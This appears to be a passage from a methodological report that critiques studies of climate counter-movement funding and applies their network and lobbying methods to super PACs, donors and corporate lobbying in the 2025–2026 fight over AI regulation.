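Justin Farrell, of Yale University, mapped people instead of money. *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement* (Farrell, 2015) uses data on 4,556 individuals with ties to 164 organisations that promoted contrarian views on climate change. Some of these people were shared board members, while many others had looser social, political, economic or scientific ties. Farrell linked any two organisations that had a person in common.

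The projected network was dense in the middle and sparser at the edges. Farrell used tax records to identify organisations that received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations between 1993 and 2013, and found that they had higher betweenness centrality than the rest. A gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time if there were no difference between the two groups. Neither an organisation's total assets nor the amount of corporate money it received predicted its centrality.

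Farrell takes this as a sign that organisations with corporate funding had entered a smaller circle of influence. That may be right, but ExxonMobil and the Koch foundations could also have picked organisations that were already well connected. The study found no effect from the amount given, which fits that explanation at least as well, since a company may need only a modest grant to gain access to a prominent think tank. The study also tested only these two corporate funders. Without the same test for others, such as the Scaife foundations, it isn't clear whether corporate money differed from other funding.

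The article does not report the network's density or compare the network with a randomised version. These omissions matter because one person with informal ties to many organisations links all of them to each other, whether that person runs a campaign or just speaks at a lot of conferences.

### What the text analysis can show

Farrell also wanted to know whether the organisations' ideas reached the news and politics. He collected 40,785 of their documents, containing more than 39 million words, and compared them with articles from the New York Times, the Washington Times and USA Today, presidential statements, and speeches on the floor of Congress.

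The comparison uses cosine similarity. A computer turns each text into a list of numbers, based on the words in it, and calculates

cos(A, B) = A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where A·B multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and ‖A‖ is the length of the list treated as an arrow. The score is 0 for texts with nothing in common and 1 for texts with the same mix of words. Suppose only two words count. A press release uses "carbon" three times and "tax" four times. A news story that uses them six and eight times scores 1 against it, because the proportions match, and a story that uses only "tax" scores 0.8. Farrell first applied a technique called latent semantic analysis, which treats words as related if they tend to occur in similar documents.

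Similarity with news coverage rose over the two decades, with scores between about 0.15 and 0.25. Similarity with presidents' statements also rose, but similarity with Congress showed no discernible growth.

Farrell then ran a regression on 1,651 yearly averages to find which organisations most resembled the news. Organisations with ExxonMobil or Koch money scored 3.74 points higher when he controlled only for the year and a baseline score. The gap fell to 3.29 points (standard error 0.96) when he also controlled for the organisation's focus, centrality, type, assets and founding year. The points appear to be on a scale of 0 to 100, so this gap is about 0.03 on the original scale. Being an advocacy group was associated with a much larger difference of 8.04 points.

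Even a statistically solid gap of this kind can't show that corporate money put contrarian ideas into the news. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so if a think tank and a newspaper use the same words in the same year, the think tank may have been responding to the newspaper, or both may have been writing about the same bill. An article that debunks a press release will share much of its vocabulary, and would count as evidence of the release's influence. Donors may have preferred organisations with good press offices, which would produce the gap even if the money changed nothing. And the 1,651 averages come from at most 164 organisations measured year after year, so they contain less information than 1,651 independent observations would.

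Farrell concludes that organisations gain influence by joining a well-connected core. That may be true, but his full regression doesn't show it. The coefficient for network centrality was −0.10 with a standard error of 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero. Once the other factors were in the model, well-connected organisations did not resemble the news more than others.

Farrell's companion paper, *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), examined which themes the organisations wrote about. According to the World Economic Forum (2015), one theme that grew more prominent among organisations with corporate funding was that climate change is cyclical. The paper's summary states that funding "influences" what the organisations produce, which is a stronger claim than the study's design allows. A later study, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian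 claims about climate change*, describes the finding as a correlation. Its researchers tried to link Brulle's funding data to specific false or misleading claims, but merging the two datasets left only 14 observations.

A stronger test of whether funding changes organisations' views would follow them before and after their first grant, and compare them with similar organisations that never got one. Research on AI safety funding should meet the same standard. If a think tank funded by Coefficient Giving writes about extinction risk, the donor may have changed the think tank's views, or may have funded it because it already held them.

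### Did anyone measure the other side?

Brulle planned to compare the funding on both sides of the climate debate. Drexel's 2013 announcement describes his study of the counter-movement's funding as the first of three parts, to be followed by a study of the environmental or climate movement and then the comparison. Climate Social Science Network's list of his publications, *Robert J. Brulle*, includes a 2014 chapter on the American climate movement but no matching map of its funders. He had also co-written a chapter on environmental foundations in 2005, too early to cover the same years as the counter-movement study.

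Brulle and colleagues do claim that conservative organisations form a "very tight network" and progressive ones a "very loose and disconnected network". This is the density charge with the political sides reversed, and it has the same weakness, because for the progressive side they cite a 2010 article and report no measurement of their own. Two years earlier, Brulle and Aronczyk had described the counter-movement as loosely coordinated.

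From what is known, funding on the pro-climate side doesn't look especially scattered. Kavate and Harris (2021), in *Climate Change and Clean Energy Philanthropy*, report that ten foundations supplied half of all funding in recent years. Gunther (2018), in *The failure of climate philanthropy*, says that large foundations pooled their money in two intermediaries so that experts could decide where to spend it. One, the ClimateWorks Foundation, had taken in $1.3 billion since 2008, and the other, the Energy Foundation, $940 million, though much of this money went abroad. On a map of shared funders, both would have the same effect as Donors Trust.

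Even so, the available totals can't be compared directly. In *Climate Philanthropy and the Four Billion (Dollars, That Is)*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet analysed $556 million in grants from 19 foundations between 2011 and 2015. Brulle traced almost the same amount, $558 million, to 140 foundations over eight years. Nisbet started with 19 influential foundations and looked at their grants for climate and energy, while Brulle started with the recipients and counted grants for any purpose. Because Nisbet chose the number of foundations in advance, these figures don't show that the pro-climate money was far more concentrated.

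### Lobbying by sector

*The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018) is the best precedent for treating both sides alike. American law requires organisations that pay for federal lobbying to file regular reports, whatever side they are on. Brulle searched almost two million records for terms such as "global warming", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 reports on climate. He then estimated each sector's yearly spending on climate lobbying by multiplying its total lobbying budget by the share of its reports that mentioned climate.

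Climate lobbying came to more than $2 billion between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9% of all spending on federal lobbying. Electric utilities spent the most, $554 million. Business associations and the utility, fossil fuel and transport sectors together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1.

That ratio compares sectors, not supporters and opponents of climate legislation, and Brulle says it would be a mistake to divide sectors that way. Utilities that burned a lot of natural gas stood to gain from the 2009 climate bill and lobbied for it, while utilities that relied on coal lobbied against it. Some companies belonged to both a coalition that supported climate legislation and one that opposed it. One political scientist Brulle cites sees this as a hedge by companies that hoped no law would pass but wanted to influence the text in case one did. Technology companies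 that endorse federal AI rules while fighting state ones could be doing the same.

The totals also varied widely between Congresses. Climate lobbying came to $58 million in 2001–2002, $716 million in 2009–2010, when a law limiting emissions had a real chance of passing, and $154 million in 2015–2016. Comparing one side's spending in 2009–2010 with the other's in 2001–2002 could distort the ratio between them by a factor of twelve.

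### The "Climate Shift" dispute

Nisbet tried a full comparison in 2011, after the climate bill failed. His report, *Climate Shift*, challenged the belief that environmentalists had lost because their opponents outspent them. Brulle, one of five outside reviewers, asked to have his name removed before publication. Joe Romm, a blogger at the progressive Center for American Progress, published a furious critique before the report's embargo ended and then, with Brulle's help, reanalysed its numbers for Grist (2011).

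The table shows how much the result depended on what they counted. Most of the figures are Nisbet's, but the third and fifth rows are Romm's recalculations.

| What is counted | Environmental side | Opponents of the bill | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, 2009 | $1.7 billion | $907 million | Environmentalists, 1.9 to 1 |
| Estimated spending on climate and energy, 2009 | $335 million | $259 million | Environmentalists, 1.3 to 1 |
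| The part of that spending free for unlimited lobbying | $64 million | $173 million | Opponents, 2.7 to 1 |
| Lobbying on all issues, with environmentalists' corporate allies | $229 million | $272 million | Opponents, 1.2 to 1 |
| Lobbying on all issues, without those allies | $12.8 million | $272 million | Opponents, 21 to 1 |
| Advertising, 2009 | $47.7 million | $167 million | Opponents, 3.5 to 1 |
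| Election spending, 2010 | $7.2 million | $73 million | Opponents, 10 to 1 |

How corporate allies are counted makes the biggest difference. Nisbet counted the entire lobbying budgets of companies in a pro-climate coalition, including General Electric and BP, as part of the environmental side's lobbying. Brulle called this an "extremely dubious assumption", which seems right, since BP lobbied on many issues and left the coalition in early 2010. But it overcorrects to remove these companies without making a similar cut to the opponents' budgets. Romm conceded that this probably inflated the opponents' lobbying, and preferred a separate count that put oil and gas companies ahead of environmental groups by about 8 to 1.

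Nisbet reported that interest groups in favour of the bill had given House members nearly nine times as much as groups against it. Kristen Bartoloni, a researcher at the Center for American Progress Action Fund, found that his source left out 15 of the 18 organisations he had named as prominent opponents, including ExxonMobil and Koch Industries. Her own count, which covered the 2010 election cycle, put the opponents ahead by nearly 9 to 1. Her organisation had taken a side, but the omissions were still a serious error.

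Romm's reanalysis is the better guide to spending on the bill itself, but that doesn't make Nisbet's question foolish. Time's *Battling Over the Climate War* took a middle position. It doubted that BP had spent much of its budget pushing for the bill, but asked why environmentalists had worked so hard to recruit corporate partners who then did so little for it. It also noted that environmental groups had clearly outspent their opponents in a 2010 California ballot campaign, and won.

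Brulle had a good reason for rejecting Nisbet's revenue figures: much of the environmental groups' money went to buying land, protecting wildlife and running the Bronx Zoo. Three years later, his own study reported total income for the counter-movement, and Capital Research Center accused him of hypocrisy. The charge is partly fair, because Brulle disclosed the limitation but published the type of figure he had criticised. The center then calculated total income for both sides in 2010, at $3.7 billion for environmental groups and $1.5 billion for their opponents. In the same summary, it reduced the opponents' figure to about $0.1 billion by counting only money for climate science, but made no matching reduction for environmental groups. Nobody in this dispute applied the same estimate of the climate share to both sides.

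### What carries over to AI policy

Most of the individual methods can be reused. Federal lobbying reports cover AI companies and AI safety groups under the same law, so a keyword search like Brulle's would work with terms such as "artificial intelligence" and the names of bills. It would mainly miss lobbyists who spend less than 20% of their time lobbying, since they don't have to report. Joint letters and coalition memberships can show which organisations campaign together, including companies that receive no grants. A topic model can estimate how much of a large think tank's work is about AI, as long as researchers use the same model for both sides' documents.

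The climate studies' long time spans are harder to reproduce for AI. Brulle and colleagues had sixteen years of tax returns, enough to show that the same foundations kept supporting the same think tanks. Many organisations in the AI dispute are only a few years old, so their tax records can't yet show whether early donors keep giving.

The 2021 study included only 501(c)(3) charities and 501(c)(4) advocacy groups, because those file the tax returns it needed. The same rule would not work for the AI dispute, because it would keep most of the AI safety network and drop Andreessen Horowitz, the large technology companies, their trade associations and Leading the Future. Super PACs such as Leading the Future report their donors to the Federal Election Commission instead, so a map of the opposing network has to draw on those filings as well.

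## Who funds and runs the super PACs that work against AI regulation?

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is the largest group of super PACs working against AI regulation. It campaigns for preemption and supports candidates from both parties who agree with it. Because it files reports with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), researchers can trace much more of its money than Brulle could trace for the organisations that opposed climate policy.

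### The committees

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker by the writer Molly White, lists four super PACs and one nonprofit. The lead committee, also called Leading the Future, takes in nearly all the money. It passes funds to Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and to American Mission, which spends on Republicans. Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres, only began running ads in mid-October 2026. The nonprofit, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) that runs issue campaigns. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* describes it as an offshoot of Leading the Future.

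There are at least two more affiliates. The lead committee has given money to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* includes Race for the Future, a federal committee that had reported no income or spending by the end of March 2026. Counting the seven affiliates separately could add 21 ties to a map of the opposing network, so they should count as one node.

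### The donors

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the lead committee's first filing, shows $50.1 million in contributions between 15 August and 31 December 2025. The Washington news site NOTUS found two smaller gifts made directly to the affiliates, and Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave again in February 2026.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
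| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz's management company, half each for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman, his wife | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
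| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway, an investor | Think Big | $500,000 |
| By 31 December 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises, the firm of Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | $250,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each | Leading the Future | $25 million |

These gifts total $75.85 million, and all but $850,000 came from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Citation Needed's page covers the campaign into the autumn but lists no large gift after February, so the committees apparently went through most of the 2026 elections without a major new donor.

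Sources disagree about whether the largest gifts were personal or corporate. The lead committee's filing lists the firm's management company as the donor of the first $25 million, then attributes half to each founder without counting the money twice. NOTUS reported that the two men gave "personally", and Transformer lists them as individual donors of $25 million each. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool 2026), published by the consumer group Public Citizen, counts the whole $50 million as corporate money. By that count, corporations supplied two-thirds of the lead committee's contributions. If the founders' gifts are personal, the only corporate money is Perplexity's $100,000, or about 0.1% of contributions.

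The filing supports either label, but a network map should count the firm and its two founders as one donor, and the Brockmans as another, because counting them separately would make the money look more widely spread than it was.

The Brockmans' node should not include OpenAI, because the company did not give the money. Claypool notes that OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' political activities, but he also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, were involved in starting Leading the Future. The map should show their involvement as a personal tie between the company and the super PAC.

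### Transfers between committees

The lead committee sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission on 15 December 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, it sent each of them another $5 million and gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. NOTUS reported that Build American AI also received $5 million in 2025, but the lead committee's filing shows a single donation of $500,000, on 9 October.

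The three main super PACs had received about $95.9 million combined by the end of March. Of that, $20 million was transfers from the lead committee to the other two, so outside donors gave $75.85 million. Citation Needed puts the combined total at $80.8 million, which appears to count one $5 million transfer to Think Big twice.

Spending figures can count the same money twice. Transformer reports that the lead committee had spent $24.39 million by the end of March, but $23.5 million went to affiliates. None of it was independent expenditure, the legal term for money spent to support or oppose candidates without coordinating with them. The affiliates' independent expenditures are a better measure, and Citation Needed reports that they total $37.6 million across 50 races.

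Think Big had received $10.5 million by March and went on to spend $18.7 million, while American Mission had received $10.25 million and spent $16.3 million. Building the Future had reported no income by 30 September but spent $2.51 million on one Senate candidate. All three must have received later transfers, and the lead committee is the obvious source.

### Why the group announced more than it reported

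In January 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Federal filings for the same period show $50.85 million from outside donors. By April, the group put its total at more than $140 million, while the filings showed $75.85 million.

Part of the gap was probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid. The super PAC said the Brockmans had promised $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), and they had paid half. The filings show that Andreessen and Horowitz's second $25 million did not arrive until February, yet the announced total rose by only about $15 million between January and April. Unless rounding explains the difference, the January total already included at least $10 million that had not arrived.

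The rest was probably held outside the federal committees, mainly in Build American AI. The group also announced in January that it had $70 million in cash, but the three super PACs' filings add up to only about $50 million, which leaves about $20 million that the FEC filings don't cover.

The two explanations together account for the numbers fairly well. Suppose the $125 million included $50 million in second instalments, half from the Brockmans and half from Andreessen and Horowitz. Then $75 million had arrived by the end of 2025, about $51 million of it in the super PACs and $24 million elsewhere. With $70 million still in the bank, the operation would have spent about $5 million. If all $125 million had arrived, it would have spent $55 million in under five months. That seems too high, because the three super PACs had spent less than $1 million apart from transfers and the $500,000 donation,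 and Build American AI was only starting an advertising campaign of about $10 million. Confirming this would require Build American AI's financial records.

In the autumn of 2026, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give the promised second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and attributes the reversal to pressure from OpenAI's staff.

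Journalists and watchdogs often repeat the announced totals as if donors had already paid. For example, Campaign Legal Center's press release *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* says the network has "raised over $125 million". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger figure of more than $180 million from AI companies and their leaders, but this includes Anthropic's donations to groups that support regulation, so it isn't a total for the network against it.

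### Shared staff and the link to crypto

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future. Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Vlasto used to work for the Democrats Andrew Cuomo and Chuck Schumer.

Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* links several other people to Targeted Victory. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, was a vice president there, and Jill Barclay, the nonprofit's legal president, was a managing director. Josh Arnold, another former executive, lobbies on AI for Andreessen Horowitz. Leamer also runs the Digital First Project, which is part of a nonprofit whose president was an executive at Targeted Victory.

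This evidence resembles what Politico collected about AI safety, and it has the same limits. Transformer followed the former staff of one firm, so its article was bound to show a cluster around that firm. A firm that works on Republican campaigns will have former employees in many conservative groups, and nobody has counted how many of those employees work on other issues. If a former employer counts as a tie here, a former job at Open Philanthropy must count as one too.

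These careers also don't show that Targeted Victory works for the super PACs now. The lead committee's 2025 filing lists four contractors, and Targeted Victory isn't one of them. Prusik Partners, a company in Henderson, Nevada, received about $386,000 of the $539,000 in operating costs, mostly for management consulting and legal fees. The other payments went to a pollster, a law firm and a compliance consultant.

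The tie to the cryptocurrency industry is stronger. Vlasto is also a leader of Fairshake, the industry's main group of super PACs, and Andreessen Horowitz is one of Fairshake's largest donors. The two operations therefore share a strategist and a major funder, and Moore reports in *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* that they also share staff.

Leading the Future also copied Fairshake's methods. In the 2024 elections, Fairshake spent more than $133 million through separate Democratic and Republican affiliates, on ads that did not mention cryptocurrency. An allied nonprofit graded candidates on their support for the industry. Leading the Future also has separate affiliates for each party, and Build American AI sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy. One of the people who ran Fairshake's campaign also runs Leading the Future's, which ties the two groups. Similar tactics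 alone would not, since any group can copy a campaign that worked.

Fairshake works on cryptocurrency law, and this report has no record of it taking a position on an AI bill. Vlasto and Andreessen Horowitz are part of the network opposing AI regulation because of their own work in the AI dispute, but that is not a reason to count Fairshake's budget. Counting it would make a large difference, because Fairshake and its affiliates had $170.4 million in cash at the end of March 2026, more than twice what outside donors had given to Leading the Future's super PACs. Moore's total of more than $321 million combines the cryptocurrency and AI industries, so using it to measure opposition to AI rules would repeat the Bull Moose Project's mistake of counting money that donors gave to other causes.

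### The Delaware companies

Super PACs must disclose who they pay as well as who funds them. On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance rules, filed a complaint with the FEC against American Mission and Think Big, alleging that they used shell companies to conceal their real contractors. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that each committee had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations. The corporations were registered on the same day, and both list a mail centre as their official address.

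By October the sums were much larger. An investigation by The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the investigation, American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. These payments total $38.7 million, so nearly everything the two affiliates spent on elections seems to have passed through these companies.

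Nobody outside the network knows who did the work. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that contractors may have feared criticism for helping to fight AI regulation. They may also have worried about losing clients, because political consultants usually work for only one party. These motives are guesses, and the complaint's claims are still allegations. Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC currently has too few commissioners to act on complaints.

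Because of this arrangement, any map that counts shared contractors can miss some of them. American Mission and Think Big each report paying a different company, so their filings show no contractor in common. If the same advertising firm made commercials for both, or for Fairshake, the filings would not show it.

### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Meta has its own committees for state elections. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reports that Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which fights state AI bills. It also reports that the company was putting $65 million into Forge the Future, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. Another Meta committee works only in California.

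Those figures may overlap. Moore reports that Meta pledged $65 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and the California committee together. Meta's commitment is $65 million if that is a running total for all the committees, or at least $110 million if it came on top of the earlier $45 million. These committees work in state races, so most of their money doesn't appear in the federal data that show Leading the Future's donors.

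There is no recorded donation or transfer between Meta's committees and Leading the Future. Meta isn't among the super PAC's disclosed donors, and the consultants that Axios names for the Meta committees, Brian Baker and the Democratic firm Hilltop Public Solutions, don't appear in the lead committee's 2025 filing. There are looser links. Meta hired Targeted Victory for a campaign against TikTok, which the Washington Post revealed in 2022, and Marc Andreessen joined Meta's board in 2008. The board seat links Meta to a donor to Leading the Future, but it doesn't show that the two sets of committees plan their campaigns together.

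Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4) that began work in March 2026 and pledged to spend more than $100 million. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump campaign official, leads it, and David Sacks supports it. According to Axios, the group planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to support or oppose. I found no recorded tie between the group and Leading the Future, but that is weak evidence that none exists, since the group doesn't have to name its donors. The $100 million is a pledge, so it shouldn't be added to money that super PACs have received.

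Some of Leading the Future's donors also support MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. The Brockmans gave it $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz have also given. These gifts may buy influence over AI policy, but MAGA Inc. supports the president's allies on every issue. Including all its donors in this comparison would tie Leading the Future to oil, tobacco and health insurance companies that may have no interest in AI rules.

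### The Bores primary

The network's biggest campaign was against Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Think Big spent about $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of all the network's election spending. Moore found that its attack ads barely mentioned AI regulation.

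Bores also had rich supporters. Public First, the rival group that favours stricter rules, spent about $15 million on his side, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Intercept investigation *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores somewhat lower, at $21.3 million. By either count, the opponents of regulation spent less than its supporters.

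Chris Larsen, another Bores supporter, shows how misleading shared funders can be. He co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple, one of Fairshake's largest donors, and financed a super PAC that announced plans to spend $3.5 million supporting Bores. A map that treated Larsen and Ripple as a single donor would link Bores's supporters to Fairshake and, through Vlasto, to the people attacking Bores.

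Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher. This was a limited victory for Leading the Future, whose main target won't be in Congress. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores told The Intercept that all the money had made AI a more prominent issue. Because $8 million was spent against Bores and more than that for him, the result can't show what the attack ads achieved.

### The general election

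The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but were much more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, about 31% of it in competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million.

Sledge's explanation is that the industry discovered how unpopular it was. Claypool told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio found that about three-quarters would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC, although a rival super PAC that favours regulation commissioned the poll. The Intercept isn't neutral either, since it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

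Unpopularity probably mattered, but the pattern could also have arisen without any change in how the group viewed public opinion. In a safe seat the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, so a group that wants sympathetic members has good reason to spend early. Supporting a sure winner in November can also earn goodwill at little risk.

The 5% figure dates from before the final week, so it isn't the final share. Among candidates in competitive races, the network spent the most supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Stan puts this spending at $4.8 million, from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. That is about 6% of the $79 million that AI super PACs on both sides spent during the campaign. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

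Leading the Future's overall record looks good if every race counts equally, because many of its candidates were never in danger of losing. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won the safe races they entered, but that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. White's $250 million total covers both industries, and less than a third of it was AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reported that the pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

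Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", because 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans and half of Leading the Future's election spending supported Republican candidates. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* measures the share of each group's general-election money that supported winners or opposed losers. This was 3% for the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, and 22% for Defend American Jobs, one of Fairshake's affiliates, compared with 44% across all outside groups. Graham might have lost even without any AI money in the race.

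The local results, where party mattered less, are better evidence of a backlash against AI. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

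## Which companies, trade associations and think tanks work against AI regulation?

Besides spending on elections, companies in the network opposing AI regulation hire lobbyists, join trade associations, fund advocacy groups and talk directly to the White House. Lobbying is the best documented of these activities, because federal law requires regular reports that name the client, the lobbyists and the topics. Clients don't have to report which side they are on, so it is hard to tell from these filings which of the clients lobbying about AI oppose regulating it.

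### Lobbyists and their clients

The broadest count comes from Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), based on a search of House lobbying reports for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres. *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 people lobbied on these subjects in 2025, or 26% of the 13,699 federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022.

A lobbyist who spent the year on hospital payments and mentioned AI once counts the same as one who worked only on AI, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of all lobbying was about AI. The search also misses people who lobbied on data centres but described the subject as "energy infrastructure".

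The reports form a two-mode network that links lobbyists to the clients they work for on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 6,110 of these lobbyist-client pairs in 2025. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, mistakes this for the number of lobbyists, but a lobbyist with five clients appears in five pairs.

The first three rows below are Public Citizen's totals, and the other three follow from them.

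| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 |
| Average clients per lobbyist | 1.26 | 1.71 |
| Average lobbyists per client | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Two-mode density | 0.0041 | 0.0017 |

Sharing of lobbyists increased, with the average lobbyist taking on more clients. Density still fell by more than half because the network grew faster than its members added ties. The fall in density therefore does not show that AI lobbying became less connected.

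These totals don't show how many clients share a lobbyist. If 2,540 lobbyists had two clients each and the rest had one, at most 0.5% of the 523,776 possible pairs of clients would share a lobbyist. If 254 lobbyists had eleven clients each and the rest had one, at most 2.7% would. The second pattern is probably more realistic, because a company's own staff lobby for one employer while hired lobbyists work for several clients. Calculating the actual share would require the individual filings.

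Public Citizen's count can't prove its claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Corporations and their trade groups account for 82% of the pairs, but the clients include some that may have no view on safety rules for AI developers, such as Netflix, the American Hospital Association and the medical device maker Medtronic. Public Citizen also isn't a neutral observer, since the same report calls on Congress to reject blanket preemption.

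AI lobbying also looks far less concentrated than super PAC funding. The five clients with the most AI lobbyists were the US Chamber of Commerce (91), Microsoft (63), Meta (55), the software company Intuit (51) and Amazon (48). Together they account for 5% of the client-lobbyist pairs, whereas Andreessen Horowitz's founders and the Brockmans gave 99% of the outside money in Leading the Future's super PACs. The difference is partly because the lobbying count includes every industry and both sides of the dispute.

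### What the companies spend

Most of the totals below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), both by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The totals for the first quarter of 2026 come from Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions armies of lobbyists*. The figures are in millions of dollars.

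| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | Just under 6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.62 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | 8.3 | 1.6 | 1.88 |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | At least 2.27 by September | 1.6 | 1.97 |

Anthropic's figure for 2025 is the sum of quarterly amounts from two Axios articles, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) and *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). According to the same articles, Andreessen Horowitz spent $2.74 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025.

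Meta spent the most in each period, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports another $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026. Meta accounted for 37% of the $71 million that the eight companies on Issue One's list spent in 2025, but the list leaves out Amazon, which spent $17.89 million according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Adding Amazon lowers Meta's share to 30%.

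These figures are whole lobbying budgets, so each is only an upper limit on what the company spent to influence AI rules. The $900 million figure for the climate counter-movement has the same problem. Issue One reports that Meta also tried to win legal immunity in negotiations over the Kids Online Safety Act. ByteDance faced the forced sale of TikTok, and Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying covered digital assets and tax as well as AI.

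Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a closer estimate by counting only lobbying reports that mention AI or related terms. It found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from such work in 2025. That figure leaves out companies' own lobbyists. It can also overstate spending on AI, because the search terms include "internet of things" and "smart glasses", and the whole fee can count as AI money even when a report covers four other issues.

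It also includes people on the other side of some disputes. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

Not all AI company lobbying is opposition to regulation, and Anthropic is the strongest counterexample. It spent more on lobbying than OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and it finances groups that support binding rules. Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic, OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz together as "Big AI". That makes sense in a study of corporate influence, since all of them have money at stake, but this comparison needs to separate supporters of regulation from opponents.

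*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), has the same problem. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. It also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That can't be right, because one of the three companies had given $40 million to Public First Action, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Its figures also can't be used to extend the table above, because a 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million.

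### When rivals share a lobbyist

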